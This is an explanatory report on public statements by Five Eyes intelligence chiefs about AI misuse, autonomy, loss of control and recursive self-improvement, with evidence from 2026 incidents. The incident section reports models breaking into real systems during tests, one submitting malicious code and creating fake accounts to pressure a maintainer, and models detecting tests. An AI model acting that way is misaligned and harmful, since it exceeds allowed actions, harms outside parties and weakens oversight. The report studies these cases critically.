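# What the heads of the Five Eyes intelligence agencies have said about advanced and autonomous AI

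## Who speaks for the Five Eyes agencies, and what kinds of AI risk do they mean?

The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Since 2025, several heads of its intelligence and security agencies have spoken publicly about artificial intelligence (AI) as more than a new tool for hackers, and some have said that humans might lose control of AI systems. Blaise Metreweli, who runs Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, raised that possibility at a conference in Doha in December 2026. Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic service, MI5, had discussed similar risks in London two months earlier.

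### The alliance and its agencies

The Five Eyes alliance grew out of wartime codebreaking. On 5 March 1946 Britain and the United States signed an agreement to keep sharing signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Over the next ten years, officials drafted appendices that also dealt with Australia, Canada and New Zealand, according to the NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*. Australia formally accepted the agreement only in 1956, and the public did not learn of it until 2005, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Intelligence partnerships* (2022). The name is shorthand for a marking that restricted secret papers to the eyes of the five countries.

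The 1946 agreement concerns signals intelligence agencies, but people now also use "Five Eyes" for cooperation among domestic security and foreign intelligence services. Most of the chiefs who have talked about AI lead those other services.

MI5, officially the Security Service, is Britain's domestic security and counterintelligence agency. It works against terrorism and against spying, sabotage and intimidation by foreign states. MI6, officially the Secret Intelligence Service, gathers intelligence abroad, mainly from human sources. GCHQ, headed by Anne Keast-Butler, is the signals intelligence agency. It includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations in Britain prevent and recover from cyberattacks. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, described its work in a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. The centre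 managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations around it in the year to May 2026, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026). The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), headed by Mike Burgess, has roughly the same role in Australia as MI5 has in Britain.

In the United States, the CIA collects intelligence abroad from human sources, the FBI handles domestic security and federal crime, and the National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence. Canada has the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) for security intelligence and the Communications Security Establishment for signals intelligence. New Zealand's equivalents are the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS) and the Government Communications Security Bureau.

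These jobs affect what each chief is likely to know about AI. A domestic service learns what its suspects type into a chatbot, while a signals agency is better placed to notice how AI changes hacking. Neither job appears to involve studying how an AI model behaves when nobody is trying to do harm with it.

### Misuse, loss of control and two related terms

Misuse means that people use AI to do harm, as when a terrorist uses it to plan an attack. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot reliably correct or stop them.

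Suppose a criminal gang tells an AI system to break into a water company's computers so that the gang can demand a ransom. That is misuse, however skilled the system is and however little the gang has to do. Now suppose instead that a software firm gives the system an ordinary testing job, and it breaks into the water company's computers because they would help it finish. It then carries on through other accounts after the firm's engineers try to shut it off. This is loss of control, because nobody wanted the break-in and the people in charge could not end it. The damage to the water company may be the same in both cases, but the police can look for the gang, whereas in the second case there is no culprit whose arrest would stop the system.

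Autonomy is separate from both risks, though the word comes up in discussions of each. An autonomous AI system pursues a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Many such systems do what their users want and stop when told to. If a militia has an autonomous weapon that follows its orders, for example, the danger is misuse.

The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Poor alignment can lead to loss of control, because a badly aligned system may try things that its operators would forbid. Whether they lose control then depends on whether they notice and can intervene. Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build more capable AI, which in turn speeds up the next round. This need not harm anyone, but it could leave people short of time, since they might have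 to find and fix faults in one generation of systems while the next is already being built, perhaps by the faulty one.

Spy chiefs rarely separate the misuse of AI from the loss of human control over it. Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?* reports that Metreweli's Doha speech covered rogue actors using AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, as well as "imminent recursive self-improvement" and the need to keep AI capabilities within human oversight. Listeners tend to pick out the risk closest to their own work. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), the extremism specialist Farah Pandith praised the attention to AI in McCallum's October 2026 speech, which touched on both dangers. Pandith described the threat as the power of AI "in the hands of bad actors" and did not discuss AI that people fail to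 control.

### What sort of evidence a chief's speech is

Agency heads usually make such remarks in an annual threat update, a public speech about the threats their country faces. ASIO calls its version the Annual Threat Assessment. These speeches are fairly new. British agencies traditionally took a "neither seen nor heard approach", as the intelligence historian Dan Lomas wrote in RUSI's *‘More Open to Stay Secret’* (2021), and ASIO's directors-general seldom spoke outside closed briefings before Burgess gave the first public assessment in 2020.

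McCallum's update of November 2022 is a typical example. He read a prepared text to an invited audience at MI5's headquarters, and the agency published it as *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022). He said that MI5 and the police had disrupted 37 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2017, eight of them in the past year, and that there had been at least ten Iranian threats to kidnap or kill people in Britain since January. But he did not list the plots or define "late-stage", so readers cannot redo the count. He was open about the reason: "We will always keep our methods and techniques confidential."

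When an agency head makes a claim about AI in such a speech, the public therefore learns that the head was willing to stand behind it, probably with access to secret material. That gives the claim some weight, but the public cannot see what the material is, how likely the agency thinks the danger is, or whether its own analysts disagree. By contrast, the alliance's cyber agencies publish joint technical guidance on securing AI systems, with practical recommendations that an outside engineer can examine one by one.

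The agency heads' statements are also meant for several audiences. *Many, varied audiences for ASIO's Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), an article in the Australian policy site The Strategist, lists foreign spies, the general public, the government, people with security clearances, journalists and possible recruits among the intended audiences for Burgess's June 2026 assessment. Companies are an audience too, and may be one of the main ones when the subject is AI. Metreweli, for example, urged developers to open their laboratories and technologies to testing. A statement meant to persuade a technology company or unsettle a foreign service may be worded differently from an analyst's advice to a minister.

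Agencies also have their own interests in speaking publicly. Lomas gave recruitment and public trust as good reasons for more openness, and cited a YouGov poll in which 58 percent of Britons had at least some trust in the agencies. A harsher view is that agencies gain budget and remit by warning, since few governments give extra money to a service that reports little threat. The 2022 speech offers some support for this. As well as describing threats, McCallum welcomed a National Security Bill that would give MI5 and the police "a greater range of tools", and said that a protective security body reporting to MI5's head must reach many more kinds of organisation, under a new name. Both changes had happened by the following autumn. The AI warning of October 2026 likewise came with a new unit inside MI5, the AI Threat Assessment Centre.

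We would expect that pattern equally from an agency that exaggerates and from one that has found a real problem and wants the means to deal with it, so the motive alone is little help in judging whether an agency is exaggerating.

The agencies could reply that they see things outsiders cannot, and that false alarms lose them the cooperation they depend on. Metreweli made the first claim directly, telling the Doha audience that MI6 was "with the labs" and had "an unusual and privileged view" of AI's promise and peril. David Vigneault, then the director of CSIS, described the problem with false alarms in a discussion at Stanford University in October 2023 (Hoover Institution, 2023). Canadian business people had not wanted to hear that investing in China carried risks, and Vigneault said that in such conversations "it's not enough to cry wolf". (The transcript attributes the line to another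 speaker, but the question was put to "David" and the answer is about Canada.) CSIS had succeeded with a concrete case, showing one business leader, who had no idea, that guidance components had ended up in Russian drones that killed Ukrainians.

Both replies are stronger for misuse than for loss of control. An agency with informants and intercepts knows more than the public about what terrorists do with AI, and some of those cases later reach court, where defence lawyers can challenge the agency's account. Evidence about whether AI systems obey their operators comes largely from the companies that build the systems and from specialists such as Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Much of that evidence is public. An intelligence agency might add to it, for instance by learning what has gone wrong inside a foreign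 laboratory, but its chief could hardly reveal what it had learned. The penalty for a false alarm is also slow to come when the warning gives no date.

An agency's statements are also not always reliable. In a speech in October 2025, McCallum accepted that the courts had "justly criticised" MI5 after it gave false evidence to three of them, according to the BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief*. The BBC was MI5's opponent in that litigation. The episode did not involve AI, but it is a reason to want support from other sources for MI5's claims.

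### The Stanford appearance of October 2023

McCallum's 2022 update did not mention AI. The subject came up eleven months later, when the domestic security chiefs of all five countries were in California for a summit on protecting innovation. The summit was their first joint public appearance, according to NZSIS's *Five Eyes summit promotes secure innovation* (2023). On 17 October 2023, Burgess, McCallum, Vigneault, Christopher Wray of the FBI and Andrew Hampton of NZSIS appeared on stage at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. They answered questions from its director, the former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

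They mainly discussed China. Wray said there was "no greater threat to innovation than the Chinese government", and Burgess called Chinese theft of intellectual property unprecedented in human history. AI came up when Rice asked which emerging technologies adversaries wanted to steal or use.

Wray gave the fullest answer. The FBI worried about AI "as an amplifier for all sorts of misconduct". Wray said the greatest danger at the time was that AI could raise less skilled, "junior varsity" offenders to varsity level, but that it would soon make the best offenders much more dangerous too. All the examples were crimes committed by people using AI: finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, composing more convincing phishing messages, and faking a child's voice to convince parents that the child had been kidnapped. Wray also feared that China would steal American AI and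 use it on the large amount of personal and corporate data it had already taken.

The second half of Wray's forecast has held up reasonably well in at least one field, bioweapons. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London said in October 2026 that the more immediate concern was well-resourced groups and states, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" (Constantin, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*, 2026).

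McCallum said less at Stanford because he did not want to "give good ideas to bad people", but he said that AI would give adversaries at every level new ideas and "new access to dangerous knowledge", possibly sooner than expected. He also said that AI could translate the thousands of hours of audio that MI5 collects from hidden microphones and pick out possible clues. Burgess said that ASIO would use AI too, but warned that a security service would put its "license to operate" in doubt if it adopted every new technique at once, including facial recognition of the whole population. Vigneault spoke about the cultural obstacles to adopting technology from private companies, and Hampton did not discuss AI specifically.

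None of the five spoke about AI acting on its own. Wray came closest when he listed "autonomy" after quantum computing, biotechnology and robotics among the technologies that adversaries covet. Nobody mentioned alignment or recursive self-improvement. The event was about theft, and Rice's question invited answers about theft and misuse, so these omissions are poor evidence of what the chiefs thought in private. But every AI danger they described publicly in 2023 began with a person or government that meant to do harm.

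## What has MI5's Ken McCallum said about AI that escapes human control?

Two years after the Stanford event, McCallum described a danger from AI that could arise without anyone intending harm. He raised it cautiously towards the end of his annual threat update on 16 October 2025 and returned to it in starker terms on 13 October 2026.

### The October 2025 threat update

In *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, McCallum (2025) discussed terrorism, Russia, Iran and China before raising "one last risk I can't ignore". The passage on AI is about 290 words long, roughly 11 percent of the speech. Only about 150 of those words concern AI that might escape control, fewer than he devoted to MI5's difficulties in the courts.

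McCallum began the passage with misuse, saying that would-be terrorists "already try to harness AI" for propaganda, weapons research and target reconnaissance, while states use it to manipulate elections and sharpen their cyberattacks. This continued the theme of his Stanford remarks about adversaries and dangerous knowledge, but he now spoke in the present tense. He did not say that terrorists' attempts to use AI had made any of them more capable.

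He then turned to MI5's own use of AI. At Stanford his example had been the translation of recorded audio. In 2025 he described software that scans large numbers of images to find the one with a gun in it, and software that searches suspects' messages for a buried phrase that reveals an assassination plot. As he described them, both tools search material that MI5 already holds. MI5 would learn little from using such tools about the risk he discussed next.

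McCallum said MI5 also had to "scope out the next frontier", by which he meant possible dangers from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". Much of the rest of the passage qualifies this statement.

McCallum hedged this sentence, calling the risks "potential" and "future" and saying that the systems "may" evade control. He did not claim that any existing system had done so. He then said that he would choose his words carefully because of "hype and scare-mongering", and that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". This presumably rules out a self-aware machine that sets out to destroy humanity, but he gave no example of what he did have in mind.

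McCallum told his audience that he was "on the whole, a tech optimist". This makes it hard to accuse him of hostility to AI, but it is little evidence of how large the risk is, because an optimist can still think a particular danger is serious.

McCallum said AI "may never 'mean' us harm", but that it would be "reckless to ignore" its potential to cause harm. His warning therefore covers more than the malicious AI of the films. It would include, for example, an AI system that breaks into a water company's computers only to finish a testing job.

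McCallum argued, with hedges, that future AI systems might escape human control, that this could do harm without anyone intending it, and that Britain should start planning for it. He gave no date, probability or mechanism. He said the public would expect MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be thinking about the question, but described their work only by saying "We're on the case."

Few people would dispute McCallum's modest claim, but it was notable coming from the head of a domestic security service. Such services exist to find people who mean harm, and he told the public that his should also prepare for a danger with no such person behind it. Insurance Journal (2025) opened its report with the possibility that AI acting without human control "could one day pose a security threat". Its next paragraph mentioned the *Terminator* films, although McCallum had expressly disowned such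 scenarios.

### What changed in October 2026

A year later, McCallum said that people had never before had to deal with an actor "smarter than we are" or one that could out-think them, as Constantin reported. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) introduced this part of the speech by describing AI as a risk in itself, apart from the people who might misuse it.

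McCallum's 2025 warning was about systems getting around human oversight, which even a system that wasn't especially clever could do, for instance if nobody was watching it. In 2026 he warned that AI could outmatch humans. The alignment problem is hardest in that case, because people checking a system's behaviour may no longer be able to follow what it is doing or spot a flaw in its plan. He had also begun to call AI an "actor", a word that security officials normally keep for states, groups and individuals.

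Taken literally, however, his sentence is about the past. Humans have never had to deal with something that could out-think them across the board, but that doesn't mean such a system is near, or that it would be hostile or uncontrollable. The lack of any earlier case to learn from is a reason to distrust confident predictions, including reassuring ones.

His account of misuse also became firmer. In 2025 he said that terrorists were trying to use AI. In 2026, according to Constantin, he said that MI5 had "caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI" to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, and that drones with AI added "a new twist". He was now describing cases that MI5 had found, although "seeking to" does not mean that the AI helped. He also said that AI was "supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders, and that it could produce propaganda tailored to individuals.

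Biological weapons were the largest addition. The 2025 list had included "weapons research" without further detail. Of the possible misuses, McCallum now worried most that terrorists might develop bioweapons or even create new pathogens, Reuters reported. He presented this as something that had not yet happened.

CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) took its headline from this warning. *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (Ronald and Paton Walsh, 2026) likewise led with AI strengthening states and terrorists. Both 2026 headlines were about misuse, whereas a 2025 headline had been about autonomous systems.

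### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

In his 2026 speech, McCallum announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC), a new multi-agency team inside MI5. It draws on experts from the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime. The centre's task, in McCallum's words, is to "separate the bluster from the realities".

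Constantin noted that AITAC is MI5's third centre of this kind, after units for terrorism and for threats from foreign states. When journalists asked how it would work, McCallum said that it would give the government "a single version of the truth", where departments might otherwise offer competing views. For example, a department that wants AI companies to invest in Britain and one responsible for policing could give ministers very different accounts of the same model.

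The model may be harder to copy for loss of control than for misuse. Terrorism analysts ask what a group wants and what it can do. If AI may never "mean" harm, they learn little by asking about its intentions, and need to know how a system behaves under pressure, how often it ignores instructions and whether its operators would notice. The AI Security Institute's staff know how to test for these things, so their place in the centre matters more than you might expect from how few of them there are.

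Specialists differ widely on how likely loss of control is, and a single agreed assessment could also hide this from ministers unless AITAC reports the disagreement along with the conclusion.

### Evidence from the incidents of 2026

In 2025, McCallum spoke of AI systems that might one day evade oversight. By the time he spoke again, some AI systems had acted well outside the limits of their tests.

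Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

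The AI Security Institute had its own incident in July 2026. During a test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no harm resulted. Institute staff had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so the conditions differed from those an ordinary customer would meet.

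When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Ignorance therefore cannot fully explain the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside one.

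The incidents began as engineering accidents. People connected powerful hacking tools to the internet by mistake, or with the safeguards off, and the tools did what they were built to do. But oversight that works only while nobody makes a configuration error is weak, and the replay suggests that better information alone would not have held the model back.

The incidents support McCallum's 2025 warning better than his 2026 one. Models acted outside the bounds people had set, but they did so while pressing ahead with an assigned task, and Anthropic's finding on concealment counts against reading its four cases as attempts to escape human control. The models also did not need to outthink anyone to carry out the break-ins. On the day of McCallum's speech, OpenAI told a committee of MPs that further incidents of rogue AI might come to light, Constantin reported.

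### Evidence on AI and bioweapons

*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. We cannot tell from the requests alone who the users were. Someone planning an attack would have reason to hide their country, but so might a scientist in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

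Scientists have also used AI to produce novel viruses. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argued that governments should respond by building layered defences before AI-enabled bioweapons become "demonstrably effective". The virus research lends some support to McCallum's remark about new pathogens, but it was done by trained scientists, and a terrorist would need much more than a design. Filippa Lentzos told the Guardian that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery all remain big barriers, as Constantin reported. She considers well-resourced groups and states the more immediate concern.

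Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test how far AI gets beginners past the first of those barriers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether 153 novices in a real laboratory completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence than a written quiz because participants had to do the work by hand. However, the trial tested models from mid-2025, more than a year before McCallum's speech, and the result does not rule out a small benefit. The trial also could not show how AI affects people who already have laboratory training, which is the case that worries Lentzos.

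The danger McCallum described is more plausible for a state programme, or for a group that manages to recruit a trained biologist, than for the typical subject of an MI5 terrorism investigation. In 2025 he said that his teams were "mostly focused on individuals and small groups" rather than larger, established networks. Those suspects are the least likely to have the equipment and experience that AI would amplify.

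### What critics made of the 2026 speech

Adler (2026) wrote in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* that the speech "read like the script of a spy movie", and gave the AI-enabled drones and bioweapons as examples. A year earlier, McCallum had promised not to forecast Hollywood scenarios. Adler's comparison fits the bioweapons better than the reconnaissance, because McCallum said MI5 had already caught terrorists attempting reconnaissance.

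Farah Pandith and Ezra Hess, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that McCallum's update "only scratched the surface" of a more immediate threat from algorithm-driven echo chambers, online feeds that keep showing people more of what they already believe. McCallum had mentioned tailored propaganda, which somebody makes in order to persuade, but a feed can draw a person towards extremism without anyone having planned it. MI5's own figures lend the criticism some support. In the 2025 speech, McCallum said that one in five of the previous year's 232 terrorism arrests were of children under 17, and described terrorism as breeding in "squalid corners of the internet".

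## What have the heads of GCHQ and MI6 said about AI autonomy and control?

Anne Keast-Butler of GCHQ said in May 2026, between McCallum's two warnings, that AI was becoming more autonomous. She did not say that people might lose control of it. Blaise Metreweli of MI6 raised that possibility in Doha in December 2026 and linked it to a development she called imminent.

### Keast-Butler's lecture at Bletchley Park

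Keast-Butler gave GCHQ's first Annual Lecture at Bletchley Park on 27 May 2026. She called AI "an unstoppable force with great opportunity", and seems to have meant that the technology will spread whatever Britain does, so the country had better learn to use it and protect itself. The full text, in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026), suggests she was not warning about machines that nobody can switch off. The line follows a list of GCHQ's own uses of AI, such as translating foreign languages, and she went on to say, "But it's also a force with risks."

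CyberScoop's *UK spy chief labels AI ‘unstoppable force’* opens by joining that phrase to a separate remark by Keast-Butler about technology "weaponized" just below the threshold of war. She made that remark much earlier in the lecture, while discussing how fast companies release AI products.

She mentioned the autonomy of AI systems twice. She first listed "greater system autonomy", alongside faster model releases and more sophisticated agents, as a sign that the AI revolution had arrived. Later, just after the "unstoppable force" line, she said that growing autonomy gave everyone "an intergenerational duty to harness and secure it for good". The word "intergenerational" suggests that she thought today's choices about AI would be hard for later generations to undo. But she did not describe how an autonomous system might go wrong, and "secure" could mean either protecting AI from hackers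 or keeping it under human control.

She was much more specific about cyberattacks. She said frontier AI was "rapidly unearthing fault lines" in technologies that society relies on every day, and that businesses had to act immediately. Autonomy matters here too, because an attacker whose model can search for software flaws by itself doesn't need to hire skilled people, but this is misuse as long as the model does what the attacker wants. CyberScoop noted that the AI Security Institute had recently reported on models that passed earlier benchmarks for finding flaws autonomously.

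Keast-Butler's main announcement about AI was that GCHQ had drawn up a blueprint for a national cyber defence capability that would use "agentic AI", meaning autonomous AI systems, to respond at "machine speed". The agents would detect and flag threats to critical national infrastructure, airlines and telecoms firms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats*, and GCHQ expects the system to be running within five years. Jon Abbott, who runs the security company ThreatAware, found that timetable startling because he expected frontier models to be exploiting gaps long before then.

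The plan would also require GCHQ to decide how much its own AI agents may do without human approval. An agent that only flags a suspicious login leaves the decision to a person, but a fast attack may be over before anyone reads the alert. GCHQ will therefore be under pressure to let the agents act, for example by cutting a power company's server off from the internet, and a mistake could cause the same disruption as an attack. Keast-Butler said that GCHQ was adopting frontier AI "responsibly and ethically", but did not say how much freedom its defensive agents would have.

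Keast-Butler said little of this two years earlier in her *CYBERUK 2024* keynote (2024) to the government's annual cyber security conference. She gave GCHQ three jobs on AI: helping to make its development safe and secure, understanding how adversaries use it, and using it to improve the agency's own work. Her examples of harm were sexual images of children, phishing emails, ransomware and disinformation, all crimes or hostile acts by people. She did not mention agents or autonomy. She did say that generative AI was outpacing the expectations of even those leading its development.

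In her 2024 speech, Keast-Butler named AI safety as a subject on which Britain wanted to engage with China, and said it mattered that China had signed the declaration on AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Speaking at Bletchley in 2026, she recalled the 2023 summit but spoke of China only as a competitor and a threat. Metreweli took up the idea of cooperation that December.

### Metreweli's first speech as chief

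Metreweli had studied AI and had been "Q", MI6's head of technology, before becoming chief, but AI was a secondary theme of her first public speech, which the government published as *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*. She said that AI, biotechnology and quantum computing were converging to create "science-fiction-like tools", and that AI-powered drones were "devastating on the battlefield". She also said that MI6 would use AI "to augment, not replace, our human skills".

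The speech included the phrase "some algorithms become as powerful as states". The rest of the sentence was about "hyper-personalised tools" becoming a means of "conflict and control", so she was probably thinking of software that manipulates people. She also said that control over new technologies was moving from states to corporations and sometimes to individuals. In each case a person or organisation is still in charge of the technology, and she did not suggest that a system might escape human control.

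### The Doha speech, claim by claim

Metreweli addressed the Doha Forum, an annual diplomatic conference in Qatar, on 5 December 2026. Her remarks there were only her second in public as chief, according to The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026). She named three connected forces, "conflict, tech and trust", and AI was involved in all three.

Metreweli said that MI6 was tracking "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks" from rogue actors, according to Newsday's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). Such actors might use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, attack critical infrastructure, or break the cryptography that protects the global economy. All the risks she called potentially catastrophic in the reported passage involve people misusing AI, although a Gulf News headline paired "catastrophic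 risks" with AI escaping human control.

Her forecast of "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption ahead" was also about cyberattacks. Constantin's *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (2026) linked the forecast to AI finding software flaws, a trend that Keast-Butler had described in May.

Another warning, that "we may face unprecedented danger", is about governments misreading each other, which is easy to miss out of context. In the official transcript, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, it follows a passage about hostile acts short of war, such as sabotage, for which states have no settled rules. Metreweli said that this raised the risk of miscalculation and escalation, and that "increasingly available and autonomous tools" would make things worse. For instance, an autonomous system might retaliate against the wrong country before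 diplomats could intervene, even if it worked exactly as its owners intended.

Discussing the "unprecedented leaps" in AI's abilities, she said that "with imminent recursive self-improvement" the world needed mechanisms to ensure that AI capabilities "don't surge beyond our ability to oversee or control them". Recursive self-improvement would threaten oversight because of its speed. Learning how a model behaves and fixing the faults found in testing both take time. If AI shortens the time between models but not the time needed for this work, each new model will arrive with more of its faults unexamined.

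Metreweli was more definite about timing than McCallum, who had spoken in 2025 of "potential future risks". But she called only self-improvement "imminent", and presented the loss of control as something people could still prevent.

### What Metreweli proposed

Most of Metreweli's proposals depend on governments and companies that MI6 cannot command. *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (Europeans TODAY, 2026) noted that she announced no agreement with Beijing.

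Metreweli's proposal for crisis hotlines and incident reporting with China attracted the most attention. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) reported that she acknowledged the challenge China poses to British security, but said the two countries could agree on these measures and on the principle that "humans, not algorithms, must remain in control".

If an AI agent built on a Chinese model started breaking into British hospital networks, British officials would have to work out quickly whether Beijing had ordered the attack, criminals were behind it, or the agent was acting without being asked. A hotline would let them ask someone in Beijing with the authority to find out. The answer might be a lie, but regular incident reporting could help with that, because a government that has admitted earlier accidents is easier to believe in a crisis. China would have to be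 willing to admit embarrassing failures, and so would Britain and its allies, whose companies build many of the most capable models.

It makes some sense for an intelligence chief to suggest this. In Doha, Metreweli said that MI6 engages with adversaries through "quiet channels" and that these adversaries were often just as concerned about the changes in the world.

She also asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test their most advanced models before release. "Released models cannot be recalled," she said. "It is a one-way door." This is true of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. If a tester finds a dangerous ability after release, the developer can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. According to Lin, Alibaba said in August 2026 that people had downloaded its open Qwen models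 more than three billion times in six months. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but that does not undo any harm already done.

Companies would have to give testers enough access and time, and someone would have to decide what happens when a model fails. Metreweli was asking for cooperation, so for now the developer would make that decision. Testing before release would also miss the self-improvement that most worried her if a company used an unreleased model to help design the next one. Evaluators would need to see how companies use AI internally to catch this.

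That kind of access has at least one precedent. In October 2026, Anthropic let six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, see about as much as the company's own risk assessors do. Lin reported that METR does not need Anthropic's permission to publish what it finds, but the company can make it leave out some kinds of information, such as customer data.

A further request was that developers give defenders access first when a model has serious offensive abilities. Hospitals, banks and software makers might then use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses before the public could use it to attack them. Developers would have to delay sales and find a way to choose the defenders. Choosing them would be awkward across borders, since a Chinese company might not include British power stations.

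Metreweli wanted people to stay involved in all key decisions as AI systems gain autonomy. People would need to agree on which decisions are "key", and whoever reviews them would need enough time and knowledge to say no. Her position is also hard to reconcile with GCHQ's plans. Patricia Titus of the security company Abnormal AI, welcoming Keast-Butler's lecture, told Infosecurity Magazine, "You cannot fight machine-speed attacks with human-speed defenses". People could set rules in advance that allow an agent to block a suspicious connection but require approval before it shuts down a whole network. They would then oversee a policy instead of each action, which is weaker control than a human "at the decision point" implies.

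Metreweli said regulation "will lag" the technology, so she also called for "an adaptive moral framework" that companies would follow without waiting "to be compelled". King Charles III had gathered industry executives that week to unveil principles for the responsible development of AI. Voluntary principles can be quicker to write and change than laws, and companies in countries with no AI law can adopt them. But a company that delays a product on principle may lose customers to one that doesn't, so companies would probably follow the framework only if their main competitors did too.

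Finally, she said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of leading industrial and developing nations, to seek a global agreement on "AI for Good". The G20 is a better forum for this than a meeting of Western allies because it includes both the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. But its agreements require consensus, so either country could block or weaken the text. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, responded to her speech the same day by stressing AI's benefits.

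As reported, none of these proposals would directly slow the research itself. Metreweli's predecessor, Richard Moore, proposed a stronger remedy for a narrower danger. In *Former MI6 chief urges AI slowdown*, he called for "slowing things down just enough" for governments and businesses to deal with models that can act as super-powered hackers.

### The prime minister's warning

Newsday reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had warned earlier that week that AI development was in danger of speeding beyond human control, and had called for urgent guardrails. He also described a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions as "AI-enabled". Some of the department's services were still down a week after the attack.

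Burnham's and Metreweli's warnings are similar, but they should not count as independent judgements, because MI6 is part of the British government and briefs its ministers, and Metreweli cited the prime minister's view approvingly in her speech. Their agreement is better evidence of government policy than of how near the danger is. The attack on the department also adds little evidence about loss of control, since "AI-enabled" suggests that people used AI as a tool and leaves unclear how much of the work it did.

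Unlike Metreweli, Burnham can ask Parliament, as prime minister, to make testing compulsory. Metreweli's argument that companies should act before regulation arrives is reasonable advice for them, but it would be a poor excuse for a government that could regulate and chose not to.

### Is recursive self-improvement imminent?

AI already writes much of the code at leading AI companies, but that alone doesn't show that progress is speeding up. A measured acceleration caused by AI would be stronger evidence, and signs that each gain brings the next one sooner would be even stronger.

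METR has found the first of these at one company. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the most important part of the case. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers speed up. The estimate also does not show how much faster the models are improving at vaguer work, such as deciding which research question is worth asking.

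A doubling of speed could be the start of a runaway process or a one-time gain. Suppose an improvement that used to take a year now takes six months. If better models keep accelerating the research, the next improvement of the same size might take three months and the one after that six weeks. If the help from AI has levelled off, the next one will take six months again. METR's figure covers only the first change, from a year to six months, so we can't use it to determine what comes next.

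Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. This supports the word "imminent" quite directly, but it is a forecast by a company with mixed motives. Anthropic has to disclose risks to investors, who may also like to hear that progress is about to accelerate.

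By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed the unusually strong result of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment.

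Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed within weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term more loosely, to mean any use of AI to help build AI. The October report is stronger evidence because it rests on measurements, but it is older.

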